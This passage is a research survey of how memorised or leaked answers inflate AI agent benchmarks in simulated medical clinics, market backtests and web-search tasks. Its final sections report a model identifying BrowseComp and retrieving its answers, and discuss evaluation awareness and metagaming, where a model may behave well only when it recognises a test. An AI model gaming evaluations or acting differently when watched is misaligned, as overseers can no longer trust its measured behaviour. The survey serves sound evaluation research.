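
Simulated clinics can draw on published case reports as well as exam questions. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) presents VivaBench, which contains 990 cases from such reports and is modelled on the oral exams that medical students take. The agent questions and examines a patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, then orders tests and gives a final diagnosis.

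Any model trained on the medical literature could have these reports in its training data. To find out whether six models had memorised them, Chiu and colleagues gave each model a report's title and first sentence and asked for the second sentence exactly as published. One version of the prompt named the journal and the other referred only to the PubMed database. They scored each attempt for overlap with the real sentence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, at 0.15, or 0.18 when the prompt named the journal. The other models averaged between 0.08 and 0.12. The researchers read the closest tenth of the attempts and found no exact matches. The models also failed to name the journals and authors, and often made them up. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the reports were "unlikely to be directly memorised".

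Tests like this catch heavy memorisation, as a similar one did with Me-LLaMA and its hospital notes. A negative result therefore makes it unlikely that the VivaBench models had stored the reports as text.

The test is much weaker evidence of whether the models had learned the answers. A doctor may remember from a case report that the man with the odd rash had a rare lymphoma, without being able to recall a sentence of the report. A model could likewise connect an unusual combination of findings with a diagnosis, which is all it needs in a simulated clinic. The researchers also tested only one sentence near the start of each report. They didn't try the method on a model known to have memorised some of the reports, so its miss rate is unknown.

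VivaBench's diagnostic scores are more informative on this point. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first choice was exactly right in 17% of cases after it had questioned and examined the patient, and in 35% after it had ordered tests. When it received all the information at once, it was exactly right in 69%. If it had been recognising published cases from the patient's story, it should have scored far above 17% before ordering tests. It might still have recognised some cases once a distinctive test result came back. Memory could have contributed more to the 69% score, and Chiu and colleagues say the models may have been trained on the data.

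Remembered answers will also affect scores on later tests, because developers keep reusing the same cases. *MeDxAgent* builds its simulated clinic from 4,421 cases in five public datasets, including 1,498 from MedQA, 847 from MedMCQA and 988 from VivaBench's collection of case reports. The developers delete any mention of the diagnosis from the case descriptions, but a model could still recognise a case it remembers.

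### A small average can hide a large problem

Given these figures, one could reasonably worry less about remembered answers. The models scored 31 points lower without the answer choices, a drop roughly nine times the estimated effect of familiarity, and any conversion into an agent test removes the choices. GPT-4's score fell by about as much in CRAFT-MD. A hospital that takes a 90% score on a multiple-choice exam to mean that a model can diagnose nine in ten patients is making a mistake that has little to do with leaked questions.

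The way a case is written can also affect scores more than remembered answers do. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks*, compared different descriptions of the same emergency patients from MIMIC-IV. Benchmark developers often start from a discharge summary, which a doctor writes after the diagnosis is known, so it may dwell on the symptoms that turned out to matter. The researchers had a model write summaries in the usual benchmark style. They compiled a second description from the patient's earlier illnesses and what the hospital recorded on arrival, such as the main complaint and vital signs. Four language models chose the right diagnosis from 50 categories in 39.7% of cases with the benchmark summary, 25.4% with the second description and 45.3% with the patient's history taken straight from the discharge summary.

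Deleting diagnosis names did not narrow these gaps. Six interactive agents also scored higher with the benchmark text. The 14 to 20 points are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra detail would have come up when the patient spoke to the emergency doctor on arrival, and MIMIC-IV has no notes of that conversation. Even half of that limit, 7 to 10 points, would be more than 3.6 points.

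But a small rise in the average score can hide a large rise on rare cases. Suppose a test has 200 cases, ten of which are rare emergencies. Eight of the ten were in the model's training data, and it solves nine, compared with four without memory. Those five extra cases raise the overall score by only 2.5 points, but they raise the score on emergencies from 40% to 90%. A hospital relying on these scores would miss the warning it most needs, that the model fails most of these emergencies when it can't remember the answers.

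Memory might cluster in this way because doctors publish case reports about unusual patients, and teachers and websites repeat the most striking ones. The reconstruction study provides some evidence for the opposite, since the questions that models could reconstruct were mostly built on standard textbook associations, and models would solve many of those without remembering them. Neither that study nor VivaBench's memorisation test breaks its results down by how rare or dangerous the condition is, so the clustering remains a plausible guess. Checking it would take little work, because Nananukul and Kejriwal have released their outputs for every question, and a few doctors could mark which questions describe emergencies.

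A few points can also change which model a hospital buys. On the multiple-choice exam, the top two models in the table are 0.2 points apart. If one model's training data had included slightly more of the test than the other's, the difference could reverse their order.

### The missing experiment

To measure how much remembered answers raise scores in a simulated clinic, a developer would need to run old public cases and newly written ones of equal difficulty, keeping everything else in the clinic the same. The new cases would have to stay offline until the test was over. Each old case could be paired with a new one that has the same diagnosis, such as an overactive parathyroid, but different details.

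The developer should also give every case to the model as a written exam question. Suppose the model scores 80% on the old questions and 74% on the new ones. If it then solves 55% of the old cases and 49% of the new ones in the clinic, interaction has not reduced the benefit of memory. If it solves 55% and 54%, interaction has removed most of that benefit. The clinic would also need to block web access so that agents could not look up the old cases.

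It is hard to match the old and new cases in difficulty. The comparison by Zhu, Li and Mao suggests that if the old cases came from polished case reports and the new ones from arrival notes, a model that remembered nothing could still score 14 points lower on the new ones. The same kind of author should therefore write both sets from the same kind of material. Doctors who know neither set could then attempt both, and if they also did worse on the new cases, the sets would not be equally difficult.

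The experiment would also have to be large. With accuracy around 50%, a developer would need about 2,450 cases of each kind for a good chance of detecting a four-point difference, though careful pairing would reduce that number. Detecting a ten-point difference would take only about 400 of each. LiveClin's physician review cost about $30 per case, so reviewing 2,450 new cases would cost around $73,000.

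Several studies have parts of this design. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* has a suitable setting, because its old and new cases come from the same journal series and run in the same interactive clinic. The effect of memory also matters there because OpenAI's o3 reached 78.6% accuracy, while experienced physicians averaged 20%. But the 56 recent cases are too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and nobody matched them with the older cases for difficulty.

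*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines how far a doctor's opinion sways a model, but it also compares each model's results on cases from before and after its training cutoff. The study used 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. Across 21 versions of eight models, it found no consistent advantage on the older cases. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small. If 40 cases came before a model's cutoff and 21 after, and the model was right about three quarters of the time, its scores on the two groups would have to differ by roughly 20 points before we could be confident the difference was real. The models also received each case as a written description and did not have to find the facts themselves.

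The 2026 version of the safety benchmark from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) has the closest match between seen and unseen cases. Its 100 basic cases come from questions that doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, and physicians changed the details to protect patients' identities. Each case has ten variants. The researchers published 30% of the material in June 2026 and kept the rest private. Models that did well on the public part also did well on the private part, with a correlation of 0.95.

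As with AgentClinic, a correlation cannot rule out score inflation that all the models share. Wu and colleagues therefore also contaminated two systems on purpose, by putting the public cases and their recommended answers into Gemini 3.5 Flash's prompt and by training MedGemma 1.5 4B on them. Both then scored nearly perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main evaluation showed that pattern.

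This shows that the split can detect a model that has learned the public cases thoroughly. It provides little evidence about a gain of three or four points, and many of the models were probably trained before the cases were published. Newer models may have seen them. A developer with access to the private cases could test those models on both parts in one simulated clinic. This would come close to the missing experiment, and the only work needed would be converting the cases.

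## Whether trading agents remember the markets they are tested on

Remembered answers probably add a few points to medical scores, but they could help trading agents more, because the answers to trading tests are public. Developers usually test a trading agent with a *backtest*, which replays a past period in the market. On each simulated day, the agent sees prices and news up to that day and decides what to buy or sell. The simulator fills the agent's orders at the actual prices that followed and adds up the profit.

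Later prices serve as the answer key for a backtest, so nobody has to write one. Those prices are also in newspapers and databases, along with articles explaining each big move. An agent that starts a backtest in January 2023 may know from its training that Nvidia's shares soared that year. It could buy them for that reason and still give a sensible argument based on the latest prices in the backtest. This is *look-ahead bias*, in which a model knows or is shown what happened later. Every day before the training cutoff may be familiar, so in the earlier formula, score inflation depends on how much that familiarity helps.

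### Returns that fall after the cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Profit Mirage* that trading agents mostly recall market history. They ran five published agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021, which GPT-4o could remember, and from July to December 2024, which it could not. The market rose by about the same amount in both periods, 13.79% and 13.35%.

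All five agents had lower total returns in the later period, with declines ranging from 50% for TradingAgents to 72% for FinMem. These are relative declines, so an agent whose return fell from 40% to 15% would have a decline of 62.5%.

The researchers then altered the agents' inputs for ten large US companies, on 30 dates each between January 2022 and June 2023. They removed news events, replaced price histories with averages or random paths, and changed financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This suggests the agents were reciting from memory, but the test has no baseline for how often a sound agent's predictions should change. An agent that nearly always says "hold" would also give mostly unchanged predictions without remembering anything.

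The recall test is more convincing. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 answered 2,000 questions about the same 18 months, such as Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022. A price within 1% of the real one earned full credit, and one within 3% earned half. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how shares reacted to events. The models could clearly recall this history, but the test doesn't show whether they use it when they trade, because a direct question about a date invites recall and a trading prompt may not.

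### A remedy that changes the past

To stop agents from reciting market history, Li, Zeng and colleagues built FactFin, in which the language model writes a trading strategy as a program instead of choosing each trade. A search procedure produces variants of the program and keeps the ones that perform well. A simulator then alters the historical data, for example by adding noise to prices, runs each strategy on both versions, and penalises strategies whose decisions hardly change. The rule "buy Nvidia throughout 2023" would fail because it gives the same order whatever the prices are, while "buy when the price rises above its 50-day average" would do better because its orders depend on the prices.

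FactFin's predictions stayed the same after such changes 24% to 34% of the time, depending on the asset, compared with 64% to 92% for nine other systems. FactFin selects strategies whose predictions respond to these changes, so the improvement is unsurprising. It is also not evidence of skill, because an agent that chose at random between buying, selling and holding would repeat its choice about a third of the time.

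FactFin's returns after GPT-4o's cutoff are better evidence. From July 2024 to June 2025, it earned more than the other systems on all six assets tested. It made 36.7% on Apple, whose shares fell by 3.4%. But six assets over one year are a small sample, and the other five assets all rose by at least 28%.

### The same market with and without names

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) avoids comparing different periods. Its benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three stretches of the US market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the decline of 2022 and the rise of 2026. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives price indicators and headlines for 56 large companies and returns a list of orders. The simulator fills the orders at the next morning's prices and includes trading costs.

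Agents trade each period in two versions. In a named run, they see the real companies and dates. In a blind run, codes such as S01 replace the companies, day numbers replace the dates, and every price starts at 100. The software also masks company names and famous products in the headlines. The market is otherwise identical, so a difference in results cannot come from one run covering an easier period.

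Wang first asked the models, without giving them any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

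Yet this knowledge hardly helped. Across 43 pairs of runs with the same model, period and random seed, runs with real stock names returned an average of 1.3 percentage points more than runs without them. When GPT-5.6 Luna forecast a stock's next 20 days from the same data with and without its real name, the name did not improve the forecasts.

The names mainly led agents to hold more stock. A portfolio's *beta* measures how strongly it moves with the market, so a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to gain or lose half as much as the market. Beta was higher in the named run in 38 of the 43 pairs, by 0.21 on average. The table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's averages over six blind and six named runs in each period.

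| Period | Market return | Blind return | Named return | Blind beta | Named beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +17.2% | +0.9% | +14.4% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −3.7% | −9.7% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 2026 | +12.1% | +7.8% | +9.1% | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The 2022 results are the most revealing. A trader who remembered that year would have avoided most stocks. GPT-5.6 Luna remembered it well, but it bought more when given the names and lost 6 points more than it did without them. The higher beta alone would account for about 5 of the 6 points.

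This comparison would miss any memory that works in both versions. A blind run still shows the state of the whole market, and a model might recognise March 2020 from a fall of a third in 23 trading days. But the agents didn't trade as if they recognised it. In the blind runs they held 69% of their money in stocks at the peak in February 2020 and 14% at the low in March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had raised that to only 42%.

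Wang also separated each run's return into exposure and *alpha*. Exposure is what the agent would have earned by holding the market and leaning towards certain kinds of stock, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners. Alpha is the remainder, which could reflect skill at picking stocks. Exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and none of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. A single run is weak evidence, because alpha measured over one year of trading has a standard error of about 7.2% and would have to reach around 14% to be significant. Averaging over all runs gives a more precise estimate of −2.3% a year, with a margin of error from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a general gain of more than 0.1% a year from memory or skill unlikely.

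### Why the two studies disagree

Li, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o inside elaborate systems, some with stored memories or teams of cooperating agents, while Wang gave newer models one plain prompt every five days. A model may recall more when it discusses a named company at length than when it reads a table of 56 stocks. Nobody has tested this by running the same models in both kinds of agent.

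The choice of periods probably matters too, because two periods with the same market return may not be equally easy to trade. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) used the same two six-month windows as Li, Zeng and colleagues, with five large technology stocks, and also tested simple strategies that involve no language model. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy gained or lost relative to holding the five stocks.

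| Strategy | April to September 2021 | July to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |

Random trading does not depend on memory, but it still lost 10.3 points between the two windows. If it is a fair comparison, memory could explain only 5 to 11 points of the language models' decline. If the agents behaved more like buyers of recent winners, memory could explain 13 to 20 points. A better comparison is Pitinf-Large, a commercial model designed to contain no information from after January 2020. Both windows were new to it, and its results hardly changed. This supports the memory explanation, although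 the evidence is one result per model on five stocks.

A model's legitimate knowledge, such as who runs a company and what it sells, goes stale, which can lower its later scores even when the two periods are equally easy. Medical tests have the same problem. GPT-4o's knowledge was about nine months old when the 2024 window opened. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions about events that all happened after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, which a standard check would have treated as a sign of leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie also prove that before-and-after scores cannot separate memorised outcomes from legitimate recent knowledge, however many questions a developer collects. For the same reason, steady scores do not show that a test is free of leaked answers.

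The developer needs outside information, such as results from a reference model, to estimate how far the tested model's results would have fallen without leakage, as in the earlier example of medical models A and B. Here the reference model's training should end before both periods. The comparison works only if both models would have declined equally without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately chose a weak reference model, their estimate of leakage rose. With a well-matched one, they found no significant leakage in five models whose raw scores had suggested it.

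Even a vague memory can distort a forecasting test. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 60% chance, and the event happened. The squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

Luck could explain some of the disagreement between Wang's results and those of Li, Zeng and colleagues. Two of Wang's runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. Li, Zeng and colleagues give one result per agent and period, and don't say how much stock the agents held. FinMem, which declined most steeply in their test, is known to be unstable. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026), a survey, shows FinMem's reported 23% gain on Microsoft shares becoming a 22% loss when other researchers shifted the test period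 slightly and included trading costs. Bad luck is unlikely to have halved the returns of all five agents, but they shared one model and the same two test periods, so their results are not independent.

Small open-weight models provide more direct evidence that memory can affect trades. In Li, Wang and Ma (2026), *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, the model processes each decision twice, once with the financial data and once with only a prompt urging it to recall the past. The software then subtracts part of the second result from the first. For Qwen2.5-14B, this subtraction cut the final value of portfolios from 2010 to 2020 by an average of 45% for five giant companies, but by only 1% for a small one. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, the effect on the giants was close to zero.

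One would expect this pattern if the model remembered famous companies best. However, another model, Phi-4, lost about 19% on both the giant companies and the small one, and every result comes from a single run. The subtraction could also remove some legitimate knowledge. Memory therefore seems able to raise some agents' returns, but the declines of 50% to 72% in *Profit Mirage* do not measure by how much.

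### News that arrives too early

A backtest can reveal the future even to a model that remembers nothing about the period. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, but US markets normally close at 16:00 and companies often publish their results a few minutes later. If a share closes at $100, the company announces excellent results at 16:05, and the share opens the next morning at $104 and stays there, such a backtest shows the agent the results before the close and lets it buy at $100, for a gain of 4%. A real trader could have bought only at $104 and would have gained nothing.

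Wang measured this effect with a simple rule on the 2026 data. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports better-than-expected results or a raised outlook, and bets against it after bad results or a lowered outlook. With headlines matched by date and trades priced from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade, or $32 on a $10,000 trade. When each headline appeared at its publication time and the trade started at the next opening price, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points, or $6.70.

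The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close. With matching by date, trades on these headlines earned 103 basis points each. If each headline led to one of the rule's 444 trades, the other 266 trades must have lost an average of about 16 basis points, so the after-close headlines produced more than the entire profit.

Hiding company names doesn't fix this error, so a developer has to test the software itself. Wang's check replays an agent's recorded decisions on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, future information has leaked in. The choice of day matters because the agents decide only every fifth day. When Wang planted leaks, a check on fixed days missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs. A check on decision days caught all 48 planted leaks across the three periods.

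### A list of future winners

The choice of companies can also build knowledge of later events into a test. Wang's 56 companies are among the largest in the US today, and some are on the list because they did well after 2020. The list leaves out companies that shrank or failed, which creates *survivorship bias*. An equal investment in all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The advantage was about 6 percentage points in 2022 and had disappeared by 2026, as expected, since a list of today's largest companies contains less hindsight about more recent markets. Some of the 2020 gap may also exist because the index fund puts more money into bigger companies.

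An agent can profit from such a list without memory or skill. A blind run leaves this advantage in place, because replacing a company's name with a code such as S01 doesn't change its returns. Wang therefore compared each trade with the same trade made on the same day in a random stock from the same list and sector. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where a run without skill would rank at the 50th. Nguyen and Pham recommend avoiding the problem by using the companies that belonged to an index on each date of the test. *Look-Ahead-Bench* is especially exposed to this problem because its five companies are Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Tesla.

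### Disguised, recent and live markets

Developers can test agents on long periods of disguised market history, as often as they like, provided that models cannot recognise the data. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, checked this for a test on Chinese shares in which agents see only prices and figures calculated from them. They gave ten models 200 disguised samples and asked for the company and the date. The best model had the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the company and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases. However, each sample covered only one stock on one date, and a trading agent has more to recognise because it watches a market for months.

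Hiding company names and dates changed the agent's reasoning much more than its returns. When the model Step-3.5-Flash saw real names, it justified one purchase by calling the company a "liquor leader", which it could not have learned from prices. When names and dates were hidden, it wrote only about recent gains and volatility. Its median return was −2.11% with names and −1.83% without them. An agent's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to how much memory affects its profit.

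Hiding the names also removes knowledge that a real trader would have, such as which companies make computer chips. Li, Wang and Ma ranked eleven models by their results in 2010 to 2020 and compared that ranking with one for 2025. The average rank correlation was 0.78 with real names and 0.55 with disguised ones, so in this small comparison the backtest predicted later performance less well when the names were disguised.

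Testing agents only on data from after their training cutoff rules out memorised outcomes without removing names. Nguyen and Pham describe one such test, StockBench, in which most agents failed to beat an investor who bought and held stocks from March to July 2025. The weakness of this approach is that the test period is short. With the standard error in Wang's runs, a developer would need about eight years of trading to confirm an alpha of 5% a year, and by then the model would be long obsolete. Developers must also use later test periods for newer models, so they can compare two generations only on months after both training cutoffs.

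Live trading prevents every kind of look-ahead bias, because agents trade before the outcomes have happened. It also tests them on surprises that nobody has written about yet. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents on streaming market data, for 50 days according to Wang. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also ran agents on live data, for shares and cryptocurrencies, and found that agent design affected results more than the choice of model.

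The drawback of live testing is that it cannot be repeated under the same conditions. If an agent makes money in a live week, the developer cannot rerun that week with the headlines removed to find out whether they affected the result. A model released next year could trade that week only as a backtest, and its training data may already cover it.

Records of live decisions are still useful, however. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's forecasts of past events with forecasts that older models had made before the events happened. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped abruptly at its cutoff in December 2025. This was the only sign of leakage they found in current models on forecasting questions. The organisers of a live trading test could store every agent's decisions and later use them in the same way, as a reference free of leakage.

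### Agents that build their own backtests

In a newer kind of test, the agent has to avoid look-ahead bias itself. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents no market data. A language model plays an investor who has a strategy in mind but reveals its details only when asked. The agent must find data online, write the backtest and deliver the results without using anything dated after a set day. Programs then check the dates and whether each trade came after the signal that triggered it.

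Four coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 120 sessions. They used no data from after the cutoff in 55 sessions and traded only after their signals in 63. A session also failed these checks if the agent delivered nothing to inspect, so not every failure was a case of look-ahead bias. A model without tools ran 30 more sessions, and none of the 150 met every requirement. The simulated investor was still satisfied with 35 of them, including 15 in which the agent had used data from after the cutoff or traded too early.

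Agents had only 300 seconds per turn and ran out of time on 70% of their turns, and two of the completeness checks failed almost every session. The tasks are possible, since an agent that could keep notes between attempts eventually passed all ten, after a median of 34.5 sessions each.

FinCosmos checks the dates in an agent's data but cannot detect what the model remembers. Memory should matter less in this kind of work, because the investor's rules determine the stocks. It could still affect any detail the investor leaves open, such as which companies to include.

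## Agents that find the answers or recognise the test

The agents in FinCosmos had to find their own market data online. An agent that can search for data can also search for the test it is taking, so it may benefit from a question being public even if it retained nothing about that question from training.

Looking an answer up is also more reliable than remembering it. A model may only faintly remember a rare case, but a page of exam answers gives the exact diagnosis. Using cases from after the training cutoff doesn't prevent this, because a search engine may already list a case posted on a medical forum last week. A browsing agent could therefore find even LiveMedBench's newest cases. Copies of old questions also keep appearing on exam-preparation sites and in research papers, so developers would have to check for leaks again every few months.

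### Leaked answers on six medical question sets

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, from June 2026, measures how often this happens on six sets of medical questions. Most of the results are for Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that searches the web, opens pages and answers from what it reads. The researchers could inspect every step of its runs, whereas commercial research agents reveal little more than the web addresses they visited.

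The researchers built a detector for each of their three levels of leakage. The first detected benchmark names and question numbers by comparing the addresses in the search results with a list of suspicious patterns, such as data-hosting sites, flashcard sites and the names of the question sets. The second detected the wording of a question by measuring the longest stretch of text that an opened page shared with it. The third detected leaked answers by using the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro to judge whether a page contained both the exact question and its accepted answer.

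The answer detector is strict about what counts as a leak. In the invented calcium case, a flashcard with the same 58-year-old woman and the answer "primary hyperparathyroidism" would count. A similar question about a 45-year-old man would not, nor would a guideline explaining what high calcium with high parathyroid hormone means. People checked a sample of MedBullets questions by hand and found that the detector had caught 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

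| Question set | Questions | Leaked answers found | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedBullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
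| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

The agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, which circulate widely on revision sites. It had the right answer 19% of the time just before it opened a page with a leaked answer, and 79% of the time one step later. These figures exaggerate the change because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer.

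### Separating leaks from honest searching

Search raised the scores on all six sets, and much of the increase was legitimate. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard specialist questions, the score rose by 12 points, but the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. Those leaks account for less than one of the 12 points, even if the agent would otherwise have missed every one of those questions. A hospital would want an agent to look up a guideline when it is unsure, and a test that forbids all searching cannot measure that ability.

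The researchers estimate that leaks inflated the agent's score on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. That figure appears to be the difference between its overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions for which no suspicious web address came up, 20.8%. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most two points. The rest of the difference may have nothing to do with leakage. The list of suspicious patterns includes the word "test", so the address of a page about a blood test could match, and the questions that lead to such pages may be easier.

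The inflation on MedMCQA may be larger. The agent solved 95% of the 507 questions with leaked answers and 85% of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, the earlier formula gives an inflation of 0.243 × 10, or about 2.5 points. But the questions with leaked answers may be harder, since an agent probably searches longer on difficult questions and so has more chances to find a leaked answer. For another 115 questions, the agent found the wording but not the answer, and it solved only 62% of those. If it would also have solved 62% of the 507 questions without the leaks, the inflation is about 8 points. Search raised the MedMCQA score by 15 points, so even then nearly half of the increase did not come from leaked answers.

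Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could raise its score only slightly, though they would matter more on a harder test.

Valyu, an agent that searches curated sources such as the PubMed database of medical papers, found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions. But it found many on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. The researchers give its leakage rate on PubMedQA as 78% in one place and 65% in another. Restricting an agent to reputable sources therefore helps only if the test questions didn't come from those sources.

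All of these agents received each question in full. In a simulated clinic, an agent would have to search with the findings it had collected, so it might find the original question less often. A developer could check this by running the same detectors on the web-searching agent system that Liu, Carrero and colleagues tested on AgentClinic.

### Does success follow the supplied answer?

An agent may open a page that contains the answer and still solve the problem itself. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) uses an audit called AcquaBench to distinguish solving from copying by running each question under three conditions. In the clean condition, the agent has only the documents it is meant to have. In the second, an added document states the correct answer. In the third, the same document states a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length. An agent that works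 from the original documents should do about equally well with either addition, while one that copies will succeed with the correct answer and fail with the wrong one.

One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais' second film. In the clean condition, the model wrongly named Resnais and two others. It answered correctly when the document named Alain Robbe-Grillet, and repeated the wrong name when the document gave one.

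Luo and Peng used 135 questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agent could reach the added document through a search, a tool, a memory store or messages from another agent. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the four routes.

| Model | No answer added | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added | Correct minus wrong (points) |
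|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 |

The gaps of 19 to 26 points combine a gain of 11 to 18 points from the correct answer with a loss of 7 or 8 from the wrong one. Supplying answers also made the models harder to rank. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points in the clean condition but trailed it by 0.6 when both had access to the correct answers, a difference too small to count as a reversal.

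Luo and Peng then split the answer between two documents, one linking the question to a code and the other linking the code to the answer. The two models they tested still scored 12 and 15 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. But a detector that had worked well before now failed, because it checks for a single document covering both question and answer. The answer detector in the search-time study also checks for question and answer together, so it would probably miss an agent that combined two pages to get an answer.

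A HotpotQA agent is supposed to trust its documents, so these results don't show that the models cheated. The models are also small and old. The method is more useful than the numbers, since a developer could apply it to a simulated clinic. For the calcium case, a searchable page could repeat the woman's story and give the diagnosis as primary hyperparathyroidism in one run and sarcoidosis in another. If the agent orders the hormone test both times, and rejects sarcoidosis because the result is 96, its success doesn't depend on the page.

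### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

The agents in the search-time study may have come across leaked answers while looking for medical facts. Claude Opus 4.6 went further on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts online. It detected that it was being tested, identified the test and obtained the answers, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026). Anthropic reported in March 2026 that this had happened on two of the test's 1,266 problems.

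Correcting for unintended solutions lowered the score only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. In a correction to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic flagged 11 such solutions from a version with several cooperating agents. It blocked the sources and ran those problems again, and the agents still solved eight.

A blocklist of known sites can stop an agent from finding an answer by accident, but the case suggests it is a weaker defence against an agent that has identified the test and is searching for the answers. Anthropic's original detection software also missed three unintended solutions by a single agent, which an improved version caught.

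### Recognising a test without identifying it

An agent can also notice that it is being tested without knowing which test it is taking. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. For example, Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

Evaluation awareness should matter little when an agent is tested on diagnosis, because knowing that a patient is simulated doesn't help the agent identify the disease. It could matter a lot in a test of whether an agent leaks patient data or helps a fraudster, since the agent might behave well only because it has recognised the test.

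Artificial-looking data are one likely reason agents recognise a test, as Singapore's testers suspected when their agents met addresses such as bob@example.com. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried building tests from real use instead. They took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply.

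Williams and colleagues compared these tests with traditional ones on three measures of GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness: how well the model could detect a test, how often it mentioned one in its reasoning, and how often it engaged in *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. In the tests built from conversations, the rates were close to those in actual use, while traditional tests produced much higher ones. In tests written to check the model's alignment, graders also judged more often that such reasoning had affected its decisions.

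This is good evidence for seeding safety tests from real use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of artificial-looking data. Traditional tests often use extreme requests, and a model may recognise the test more from the request than from the fake email address. The main experiments also covered chats. Williams and colleagues found tool use harder to imitate because a tool's output can depend on the state of an outside system, as it does for many tools in a simulated hospital.

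*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to keep tasks ordinary while changing their surroundings. The UK's AI Security Institute collected tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code and ran summaries of them in its test software. The institute warns that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable. If nobody would yet give a model a particular high-stakes task, the model could reasonably suspect a test however real the files look. For example, an agent asked to approve a $10 million bank transfer alone might find the request odd even if the simulated accounts were flawless.

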